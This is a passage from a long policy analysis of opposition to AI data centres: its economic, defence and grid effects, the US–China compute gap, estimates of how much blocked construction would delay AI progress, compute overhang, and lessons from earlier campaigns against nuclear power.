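A national halt would be much more serious than a few cancelled projects. If the whole $600 billion of spending stopped, and half of it would have been spent on imports, US production would fall by about 1% of GDP, before counting the effects on shops, suppliers and share prices.

In October 2025, the forecasting company Oxford Economics modelled a milder shock, in which technology investment slowed while technology shares fell. In that scenario, US growth in 2026 dropped to 0.8%, which the company's lead economist called "flirting with recession" (Fortune, 2025). The International Monetary Fund now forecasts growth of 2.3% for the year (The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, 2026). AI spending has risen a lot since Oxford Economics made its estimate, so the same shock might do more damage today.

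Falling share prices could spread the damage faster than idle building sites would. Reuters attributes most of the growth in consumer spending to richer households, whose wealth had risen with the stock market before a recent AI-led sell-off. Companies would also still owe money for things they could no longer use. According to Axios, the Financial Times found that six of the largest had committed to nearly $1.5 trillion of purchases, much of it for AI infrastructure, and about another $1.5 trillion of leases.

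However, the left-leaning economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that AI is drawing workers and materials away from other kinds of investment. Spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If data centre construction slowed gradually, some of its electricians could build factories or homes instead, and the economy would lose less than AI now contributes. They could not all switch at once, so this would offset less of the loss from a sudden ban.

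Baker also thinks that relying on AI leaves the economy exposed if the boom is a bubble. A researcher at Columbia Business School estimates that investment in AI infrastructure could average 2.8% of GDP during the build-out, more than investment in railways at its peak, with private lenders carrying a growing part of the risk. Slowing the boom early could make a crash smaller, but it would cost money if AI turns out to be as profitable as investors hope.

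### Defence and cyber security

The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* argues that the state's pause leaves the whole country more vulnerable. It quotes Senator John Fetterman, whose response to the pause was "China wins", and Senator Chuck Schumer, who warned in 2025 that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind militarily. Neither quotation shows how much computing the armed forces need or how much a pause would take from them.

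In the NAACP's case against xAI, the Justice Department argued more specifically that cutting off power to the company's data centre would threaten AI that supports military operations. But that data centre already exists, whereas blocking a new one would not take any working computers away from the Pentagon. In an emergency, the government could also give the military priority on existing machines.

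The security argument is stronger for future models. A country with more computing power can probably train better models sooner, and its defenders can use them to find and fix software flaws before an enemy exploits them. The same models can also help attackers, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. More computing power therefore helps defence most if defenders get the new models first and the country stays ahead of its rivals.

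### The lead over China

In May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the computing power in the world's advanced AI clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The European Union had less than 5%.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's large sites, a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The site has 170 megawatts of computing hardware. With 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and about 18% of its megawatts, it gets only about 40% as much computing from each megawatt.

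The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site with 7% of the record capacity is a little over two years behind. A one-year pause in the United States would close much of that gap if China built as fast as American companies have.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is only about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

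Chips appear to limit China more than buildings do. Horinger's first building opened about 20 months after workers began clearing the land, and the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly about 76% full. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. If both estimates are right, Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

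Selling chips to China could shrink the American lead much faster than a county's refusal to rezone land for a data centre. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide roughly as much computing power as two and a half data centres the size of Colossus 2.

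America's lead over China in computing power is uncertain, because one site can't represent a country and Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better information about how China uses its computing power. China could also make much better chips in the 2030s, and a long American halt would be far riskier then than a one-year pause now.

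### The cost of a year's delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. The model covers construction, chips, electricity, taxes and income over twelve years, and the site's remaining value after that. In the model, a one-year delay in the United States reduced the data centre's value by $543 million, or about 5.5%.

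| Change to the US project | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A full data centre of this size would bring in nearly $200 million a month, or over $2 billion a year. A year's delay costs the developer much less than that because it receives most of the income later instead of losing it, and also pays many of its bills later.

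The United States ranked second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay dropped it to fifth, below Finland, India and Canada as well. This result applies if typical projects nationwide take a year longer while other countries keep to their schedules. Several years of statewide pauses might have that effect, but a refusal in one county wouldn't.

The model also excludes rezoning fights, where opponents win most often, because its timelines begin once a project has its main permits and a source of power. The researchers call their results tentative because companies keep much of the relevant information private.

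Their figures suggest that local officials could ask for a lot in return for a quick decision. Saving three months on a 100-megawatt site is worth $178 million to its owner. Amazon agreed to pay St. Joseph County $143 million for a campus that already has about ten times as much computing hardware as a site that size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster approval for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or accept tax commitments, so they think a country can approve projects quickly and still set strict conditions.

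R Street blames over-regulation for Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Carnegie report puts more emphasis on slow grid connections and approvals. It estimates that a project in Germany takes 42 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States. The German government could shorten this wait by building power lines faster, without weakening its rules on noise or water.

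### Projects that move abroad

Developers sometimes choose another country when they can't build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite reports that some are turning from Germany to Belgium because of Germany's crowded grid. Companies also invested heavily in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia after Singapore paused new data centres.

Local opposition may also have pushed investment out of the Netherlands. Meta dropped plans for a huge data centre at Zeewolde in 2022 after strong political opposition, and announced another at Talavera de la Reina in Spain the same year. The timing fits this explanation, but Meta may have wanted the Spanish site anyway.

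American developers have less reason to leave, because they can usually look for another American site first, as Tract did near Phoenix. A national moratorium would remove that option, and companies might then look abroad for every new site.

Data centre capacity that moves abroad doesn't necessarily go to China. China was not one of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, and US export controls limit the chips that American companies could install there. The three countries that would overtake the United States after a year's delay are Canada and Finland, which are NATO allies, and India, which is a democracy. A data centre in Canada could still serve American customers, although the United States would lose the construction jobs and tax revenue and have less legal control over the site.

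Relocating to the Gulf would be riskier. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the UAE, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the region rose nineteen-fold after fighting began in 2026. The UAE falls to sixth place in the Carnegie model's prolonged-war scenario, so developers also have commercial reasons to avoid it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to share the AI build-out instead of leaving it all to the United States. They want most AI development to happen in democracies, though they don't call for it to speed up overall. This is partly because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which could make a catastrophic accident more likely. That is a reason to worry about a halt that only democracies observe, but it hardly applies to refusing a site when the developer will build in Ohio instead.

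### Strain on the grid

Adding data centres too quickly can also weaken a country, because hospitals, water pumps and military bases share the grid with them. Smith says data centres already use more than 7% of US electricity. PJM's grid, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., lost more than nine gigawatts of generating capacity between 2023 and 2025, according to Depp. He cites a study, funded by a data centre trade group, of a recent rise in PJM's capacity price, which power plants receive for being available at peak times. The study attributed about half of the rise to growing demand, mostly from data centres, and the rest to plant closures, supply problems and market rules.

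Depp argues, correctly, that a moratorium builds no power plants and leaves the shortage in place. A pause can still stop the shortage from growing while utilities build more plants, but only if the blocked projects don't move to another site on the same grid. For example, rejecting a project in Pennsylvania doesn't reduce demand on the PJM grid if the developer builds in Ohio instead, because PJM serves both states.

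Data centres can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, according to NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Voltage rose because the grid suddenly had excess power, and operators had to bring it back down. Nobody lost power, but a larger group of data centres disconnecting at once could cause a more dangerous swing. Rules requiring data centres to stay connected through brief faults would address this problem more directly than refusing to build them.

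Texas planners don't know how much electricity demand to prepare for. Companies have asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centres make up about 90% of that. Much of the requested demand is speculative. *Greg Abbott turned from data center 'epicenter' booster to skeptic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 100 gigawatts for data centres at a more definite stage of planning. Customers may pay for unused equipment if utilities build for projects that never arrive, but utilities may run short of power if they dismiss projects that turn out to be real.

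Depp says that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. He proposes making developers pay deposits, prove that they control their sites and meet deadlines or lose their place in the queue. These rules would probably sort real projects from speculative ones better than a blanket halt does. Still, the Texas pause got some developers to cooperate. Abbott's office said that three companies had agreed to the state's new standards and that at least one had abandoned its project rather than meet them.

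President Trump called the Texas pause an economic mistake. Abbott replied that companies had brought the backlash on themselves by rushing into communities without warning, and that they needed local support. His point suggests that the power to refuse could strengthen a country in another way, because officials who can say no are more likely to find out what a project will need and who will pay for it. But if officials refuse everything, developers have no reason to offer better terms.

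### Dependence on a few companies and sites

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. They also find that the New Carlisle site appears to have more than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. A fire, a cyberattack or a dispute with one company could therefore affect many customers at once, even in a country that leads the world in total capacity.

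More construction would make the country safer only if it gave customers an alternative when a site or supplier failed. Ten small sites in different regions, with different owners and power supplies, would survive a local disaster better than one campus of the same total size, but the benefit would be smaller if all ten depended on one company's software.

Opposition could spread data centres across more counties or concentrate them in the few places that still accept them. Restrictions that protect already approved sites from competition would also keep the country reliant on the same few companies for longer.

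### What each side means by resilience

R Street and other critics of the opposition mostly equate resilience with strength, and think a rich country with the best technology can withstand almost any shock. People who defend limits on data centres put more weight on keeping essential services running when something fails, which requires spare electricity, alternative suppliers and officials who can control the companies involved. A large data centre could make a country richer and more technologically advanced but less able to keep those services running.

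Better measurements could settle some of the disagreement:

| What to measure | Result that would support the critics | Result that would support limits |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies build refused capacity | Mostly abroad, especially in unfriendly countries | Mostly in other states or allied countries |
| Output and jobs after a pause | Both fall, even after allowing for imports | Other construction makes up most of the loss |
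| Defence agencies' access to computing | They wait because data centres are full | They get what they need from existing sites |
| Spare power at peak times | It stays low where officials paused data centres | It rises more than in similar places without a pause |
| Services lost if one company or site fails | Fewer where companies built more data centres | More where companies built more data centres |

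Grid operators already publish much of the information on spare power, so researchers could compare states with and without pauses fairly soon. Relocation is harder to trace because companies rarely announce that a site in one country replaces one refused in another. Researchers would need a company's internal plans or a record of how its investment changed after each refusal.

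## How much blocked data centres would slow AI

Estimates of how long blocked data centres would delay AI range from a few hours to nine years, mainly because they assume different halts. The shortest estimate is for a single state banning data centres for a year, and the longest is for AI developers' compute ceasing to grow at the start of 2027. What opponents have blocked so far is much closer to the one-state ban. The length of the delay matters mostly for catastrophic AI risk.

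### From gigawatts to days

The delay to AI progress depends on how much capacity opponents block, what share of it companies would have used for AI research and training, how much of it they build elsewhere, how long they go without the rest, and how closely that progress follows compute.

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, is OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico. With about 1.75 gigawatts planned, it is the kind of frontier campus that Masley thought opponents had never affected. In June 2026 Oracle, the company behind the project, told investors that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect no power there until 2029, and they blame organised local opposition for part of the delay. They wrote *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts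 of data centre construction.

Suppose the United States would otherwise have had 40 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2028, on its way to a possible 100 by the end of the decade. Jupiter would have made up 4.4% of those 40 gigawatts. If companies would have used the same share of Jupiter for research and training as they do of other sites, blocking Jupiter would also reduce their research and training compute by 4.4%, whatever that share is.

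The next step is to turn a percentage into time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how fast OpenAI's research and training compute had grown since 2018, and their figures imply that it doubled about every seven months. At that pace, compute grows by 4.4% in about two weeks. If AI progress keeps pace with compute, losing Jupiter would therefore put AI about two weeks behind. The general formula is:

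delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − share of compute lost))

The two-week gap would shrink over the two years that Jupiter is late, because the site would be a smaller and smaller share of a growing total. The gap would be under a week by 2030 and would close when the site opened.

A one-year halt in Texas would block much more. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an article hostile to the Democrats' plans, cites a Wells Fargo estimate that Texas has 27% of planned US data centre capacity. At that share, if the country would otherwise have added 20 gigawatts that year, the halt would block 5.4 of them.

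| Share that companies promptly build elsewhere | Delay from losing Project Jupiter | Delay from losing a year of new Texas sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 45 days |
| Half | 7 days | 21 days |
| Three-quarters | 3 days | 11 days |
| 90% | 1 day | 4 days |

The share of blocked capacity that companies rebuild elsewhere matters as much as the number of gigawatts blocked. If they rebuild nine-tenths of that capacity in Texas, the delay is shorter than if they lost Jupiter and did not replace it.

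The totals of 40 and 20 gigawatts are round assumptions. With 60 gigawatts instead of 40, the delays would be about a third shorter. If compute doubled only once a year, they would be about 70% longer, because the industry would need more time to make up for the lost capacity. Blocking Jupiter would cause a longer delay, about four weeks, if OpenAI meant to use all of it for research and training while other sites used only half their capacity that way. If Jupiter were meant only for answering users' questions, blocking it would cause no direct delay.

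Losing the site would slow OpenAI more than it would slow the industry. A developer that lost a tenth of its research and training compute would fall about a month behind, but its rivals could carry on, and the most capable model might come from one of them instead.

### The estimate of 5 to 10 hours

Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI by 5 to 10 hours, far less than the 45-day figure for Texas. He assumes that companies would rebuild none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley calls this pretty unrealistic, so he would expect the true delay to be even shorter.

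Masley gives Narayanan's result without the calculation, but one can work backwards from it. With compute doubling every seven months, a delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to losing 0.07% to 0.14% of total compute. Out of 40 gigawatts, that is 27 to 54 megawatts, or about one modest data centre.

A delay of hours is believable for many states. Maine's legislature passed a ban in April 2026, which the governor vetoed, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the capacity planned there at under 5 megawatts. The same estimate is much too low for Texas, where the delay could be weeks, unless compute matters far less to AI progress than the seven-month calculation assumes.

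### How easily projects move within the country

The biggest builders prepare for refusals by holding land in several places at once, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A developer often withdraws before a vote it might lose, so that opponents elsewhere have no public defeat to cite. It then tries a friendlier county, submits a smaller design, or picks old industrial or unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. Developers abandon many sites this way without anyone recording a cancellation.

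Supporters of bans also worry about projects relocating, and AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that they may move to neighbouring states. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, delay is so costly that a developer with a second site ready for power has a strong reason to move the project there.

Moving can still be slow, because a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several large metropolitan areas. The table above counts capacity as replaced only if companies replace it promptly, so a slow move belongs in the top row until the new site opens.

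The share of blocked capacity that gets built elsewhere probably falls as more places refuse. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* says builders can go around the places that refuse, "but only up to a point". If one county refuses, builders still have thousands of others to choose from. But Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* cites an estimate by the investment bank Evercore ISI that Texas, Georgia and Ohio together have more than 40% of all planned US capacity. If all three stopped building in the same year, the remaining states would have to find land, power and willing officials for two-thirds more capacity than they had planned. They probably couldn't do that within the year, so a halt in three big states could delay AI by much more than three times as long as a halt in one.

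### Two equations for progress

The calculations so far assume that AI progress keeps pace with compute. Whitfill and colleagues have a theory of why it might. They measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate. METR, which tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

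Their first equation links the time horizon to compute and algorithms:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that developers use for training, and A is the efficiency of their algorithms. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. F is whatever function turns C and A into a time horizon.

Their second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

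The left side is the speed of improvement. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ is how much additional experimenting helps. The number β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Under the second equation, if E stopped growing, algorithms would improve by a smaller percentage each year. To keep up a steady rate of improvement, researchers need steadily more compute for experiments. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A shortage of compute therefore slows progress in two ways, because developers train smaller models than they would have and also find better algorithms more slowly.

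Together, the equations imply that the growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute. If compute doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, the time horizon would also take twice as long to double. The multiple is constant only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of AC multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues think it is, because both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates for years.

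People also find algorithms, and a moratorium wouldn't stop companies from hiring, so Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the second equation. They used an estimate that staff account for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and compute for one-third. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute, so extra staff could make up for little of the lost compute. Some better algorithms also work only on very large models, which would make it even harder for staff to compensate.

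The researchers tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, and it nearly did. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive.

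### From 2029 to 2033

Under OpenAI's plans, its compute would grow at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues used their equations to forecast how much this slowdown would delay AI progress. If the old rate continued, an AI that could do a month-long task with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2029. With the slowdown, it would arrive in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

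The delays are longest for the hardest tasks, because developers would reach those milestones after growth in compute had slowed. They would reach the easier ones before 2028, while compute was still growing fast.

This slowdown came from OpenAI's spending plans, not from protests, and the paper describes the scenario as primarily illustrative. To cause a similar delay, opponents would have to hold down the growth rate of compute for years. Blocking a single site, even a huge one, reduces total compute once but doesn't change its growth rate. This is why blocking Project Jupiter delays AI by two weeks in the earlier example, compared with four years for OpenAI's slowdown.

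The equations also exclude by assumption a scenario that worries researchers, a "software-only singularity" in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. This can't happen in the second equation because only compute drives research there. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a process begins. If AI systems became good enough at research to need far fewer experiments, stopping construction would slow progress much less than the equations suggest.

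Later measurements put the doubling time well below seven months, which makes the forecast look too slow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks at an 80% success rate.

If OpenAI's compute grew roughly as planned, at about the old rate, something besides compute must have contributed to the acceleration. That would weaken the case for the rule that halving compute growth halves progress. The rule could still hold if developers bought compute much faster than planned or shifted a lot of it to research.

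The faster trend also brings the milestones forward. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, developers would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. That would remove the four-year delay for this milestone, although harder milestones could still be delayed.

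### If compute stopped growing altogether

One developer of the AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, used it to simulate a far more drastic halt, in which training and experiment compute stop growing after a chosen date. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. Without this halt, and with the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, the model forecasts an automated coder in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later.

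| Compute stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

With a halt in 2027, three years of AI progress would take twelve. The developer's rough explanation is that about half of progress comes from using more compute for training, and that half would stop. The other half comes from better software, and around 70% of the growth in research effort behind it comes from having more compute for experiments. Software progress would slow gradually because researchers would still have the machines they already own. It would average about half its normal speed over the first dozen years, leaving overall progress at about a quarter of its normal speed.

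Stopping in 2029 would delay the automated coder by only about a year, because companies would have had two more years to add chips and would have much less progress left to make. But it would delay superintelligence by almost four years. People worried about losing control of AI may value those years most, because that is when the systems would be most dangerous.

The results depend heavily on judgement. The estimates of how much experiment compute speeds up research come partly from interviews and surveys. The explanation of the fourfold slowdown leaves out AI systems that speed up AI research, though the developer thought its omissions might roughly cancel out. The model itself leaves out AI that designs better chips, so the developer thinks it probably understates, at least slightly, how much the 2029 halt would slow the step from automated coder to superintelligence.

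A national moratorium that Congress passed in 2027 might work more like the 2029 halt than the 2027 one. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* quotes Praveen Agrawal, who runs a British bank's business in India, as saying that data centres already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. He thinks the bigger risk is to later projects. Agrawal isn't an infrastructure specialist, but his reasoning fits any law that lets companies finish the data centres they have started building.

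Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill might have an effect sooner, because it would also ban upgrades to existing data centres. If it covered half-built sites too, compute in the United States could stop growing soon after the law passed. But neither version of the run describes a halt in one country, because in both, developers cannot move to another country.

### What has delayed data centres so far

In spring 2026, many headlines claimed that half of the data centre capacity due in the United States that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from figures by the data firm Sightline Climate that Bloomberg published on 1 April. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the figures showed that developers expected to open about 12 gigawatts during the year, but only about 5 were under construction.

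Knuhtsen and colleagues think the 5-gigawatt figure is far too low. Using permits and satellite images, they counted more than that under construction by the two biggest cloud companies alone, for their own use. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the large cloud companies' own sites by only about 1%, and its forecast for buildings they lease from other firms by less than 5%.

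They argue that most of the "delayed" projects were never going to open in 2026. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. Opponents mostly stop speculative projects like this, so much of the capacity counted as blocked would probably have had little effect on AI anyway.

SemiAnalysis sells its own forecasts to investors and has an interest in making a rival's forecasts look careless. Still, both firms find that a large part of the announced capacity won't open on time, but they disagree about whether anyone should have believed the dates. Later, in October, The Week's *Data centers* reported that Goldman Sachs expected only half of planned capacity to materialise in the near term, and that first-time developers were responsible for almost half of the US pipeline.

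Even serious projects run late for reasons unrelated to opposition. Nebius, a cloud company, and its developer planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site in four months. It took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer to install than the building's shell did to build. At a site in Denton, Texas, weather and a redesign of Nvidia's equipment contributed to a delay.

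Electrical equipment is now one of the worst bottlenecks. Some transformers depend on a single component with a waiting time of three to five years, and several of the biggest manufacturers have sold their main products three or four years ahead. Project Jupiter's developer could not say exactly which turbines it would use, because that depended on which ones it could buy.

Developers pay deposits to hold places in the queues for equipment such as transformers. If a project with a transformer on order fails, the manufacturer gives its place to the next buyer. When the supply of transformers limits how much the whole country can build, blocking one site therefore mostly helps another to open sooner, and the total built hardly changes. Blocking sites reduces the total only where land and permits are scarcer than equipment.

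Project Jupiter shows how opposition can combine with other causes of delay. To avoid stricter federal rules, the developer split its gas turbines between two power systems, each meant to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State officials found that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months. Oracle dropped the turbines and proposed fuel cells, which would pollute much less.

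The fuel cells still needed gas, and in March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the only pipeline cross state land. Federal officials objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May they opened a full review of the route. According to The Week, Oracle has since sent a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events beyond its control stop it from meeting a contract. Local opponents slowed each step without having to win a vote. Commenting on a pipeline may therefore delay frontier AI more than defeating a speculative rezoning.

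### Signs of a slowdown

Epoch AI's figures show no slowdown in the growth of the largest AI data centres, which suggests that refusals are not yet slowing AI. The record for a single site is still doubling every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity.

However, these figures are weak evidence about the effects of the 2026 refusals. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a data centre can take more than four years to complete after the land is bought. Amazon was much quicker at New Carlisle, but most of the projects opponents stopped in 2026 would not have opened before 2028. Until then, the number of large sites will mostly depend on decisions officials made before the backlash grew.

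Compute growth may slow by then even if no data centres are blocked. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to build and cost so much that investors will want to see results before paying for the next step. Anyone who compares growth before and after 2026 will have to allow for this to avoid crediting opponents with a slowdown they didn't cause.

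An effect may appear sooner in the companies' own plans. Hindustan Times, citing a person familiar with the talks, reports that on the morning after the November elections, OpenAI's senior leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for data centre capacity in 2027. Anthropic had warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent facilities it needs, but this is weak evidence because companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors. A cut in OpenAI's planned capacity would be much better evidence, especially if OpenAI named the states where it had lost the capacity.

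### Compute overhang

A temporary halt to data centre construction might delay AI by less than the length of the halt because of compute overhang, the unused potential that builds up in the meantime. Chip factories could keep running and utilities could keep adding power stations. Companies could then quickly install the stored chips and run improved algorithms on them.

Whitfill and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how large the jump would be. Suppose a halt lasts two years, compute would otherwise have doubled each year, and companies make up the full fourfold increase soon after the halt ends. With unchanged algorithms, four times as much training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 1.9. Without the halt, two years of compute growth would have multiplied it by about 3.4, because researchers would also have used the extra compute to find better algorithms. So the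 jump would recover about half of the lost progress, counted in doublings. The rest would take longer, since researchers would first have to run the experiments they had missed.

A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady growth to the same point, because companies and regulators would have less time to notice and respond to each new ability before the next one appeared. But the halt would also have given them two years in which models did not become much more capable. Whether that delay is worth the risk of a sudden jump depends on how much useful safety work they can do without the larger models.

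An overhang can form only if there are chips that nobody can use, and for now companies are short of chips. Newman (2026) describes the shift to a shortage in his title, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, and compares AI to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because its ingredients already existed. Bloomberg's Chris Bryant warned in October that the shortage could reverse, leaving AI companies with too many chips and too few data centres to run them in, according to The Week's summary of his column. If that happens while construction is slow, a small overhang will form even without a moratorium.

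If chipmakers expected a halt to last, far fewer chips would be stockpiled for when it ended. Chipmakers would have little reason to make chips that their American customers couldn't install, and Sanders's bill would also stop them from exporting AI hardware to most other countries. They might cut production or make chips for phones and cars instead. Chips already in storage would go out of date. When construction restarted, companies would have to wait for factories to make new AI chips as well as for data centres to be built, so most of the delay would remain.

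The effect would also depend on how the halt ended. If Congress simply let it expire, every company would rush to build at once. According to Heffernan, the halt in Sanders's bill would end only after Congress had passed laws that, among other things, gave each community a veto over each site. Companies could then add compute only as fast as communities agreed to it, so a long halt would probably be followed by slow growth instead of a sudden jump.

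Refusals by single towns create almost no overhang. The company usually builds elsewhere and installs its chips there. If it can't find another site, it has no stock of finished buildings to switch on when a ban ends, and other buyers take its place in the queues for chips and transformers. The danger of a sudden catch-up comes mainly from the large halts that could slow AI by years.

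## What earlier campaigns against technologies did to risk

Most of the data centres that opponents have stopped would not have opened yet, so nobody can measure how stopping them affects risk. The effects of older campaigns have had decades to appear. Opponents of nuclear power, nuclear weapons, genetically modified (GM) crops and fracking all had some success, but other hazards often replaced the ones they had fought.

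| Campaign | What it helped to stop | What took its place | Risk that fell | Risk that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Some of the reactors that utilities cancelled | Mostly coal | Reactor accidents | Air pollution and climate change |
| Nuclear power, Germany | All 17 working reactors | Coal, gas and imported power | Reactor accidents | Air pollution and climate change |
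| Nuclear freeze | Perhaps medium-range missiles | Longer-range weapons stayed | Perhaps nuclear war | None that historians agree on |
| GM crops, Europe | Nearly all commercial planting | Ordinary crops and imported GM feed | Unknown hazards, resistant weeds | Probably insecticide use |
| Fracking, New York | Shale gas drilling in the state | Gas from Pennsylvania and elsewhere | Pollution near would-be wells | Perhaps pollution near other wells |

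### Nuclear power in the United States

US utilities ordered about 250 reactors, most between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and cancelled roughly half. The R Street Institute blames federal and state over-regulation for the industry's decline. If that is right, protesters were partly responsible, because they had demanded many of the rules.

But money and demand probably mattered more. Utilities had planned for electricity use to keep growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil shock of 1973 it grew less than half as fast. Reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their first estimates, and high interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. New orders had all but stopped by 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In Washington State, a group of public utilities abandoned two unfinished reactors in 1982, when it could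 no longer pay for them and the region no longer seemed to need them.

Protesters could have caused some of the extra cost, since hearings and lawsuits slow construction. France also had large protests, including one in 1977 at which a protester died, but its government controlled the utility and built dozens of reactors anyway. American opponents had more ways to interfere, and the industry they opposed was already in financial trouble.

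Protest was clearly decisive at Shoreham, on Long Island. The utility finished the reactor, at a cost of about $6 billion, but federal rules required an evacuation plan, and county and state officials refused to take part in one. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, which had never run at more than low power. Opponents succeeded without winning the argument over the reactor's safety, because the plant needed officials' cooperation on evacuation.

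American coal plants more than doubled their output between 1973 and 2000. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but reactors would have replaced part of it.

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many deaths result from replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels. For each terawatt-hour of electricity (a billion kilowatt-hours), they assumed about 29 deaths from coal, 3 from gas and 0.07 from nuclear power, mostly from air pollution and accidents. They also assumed that, without nuclear power, fossil fuels would have generated all the electricity it had supplied worldwide since 1971. On that basis, nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths by 2009 and caused about 4,900.

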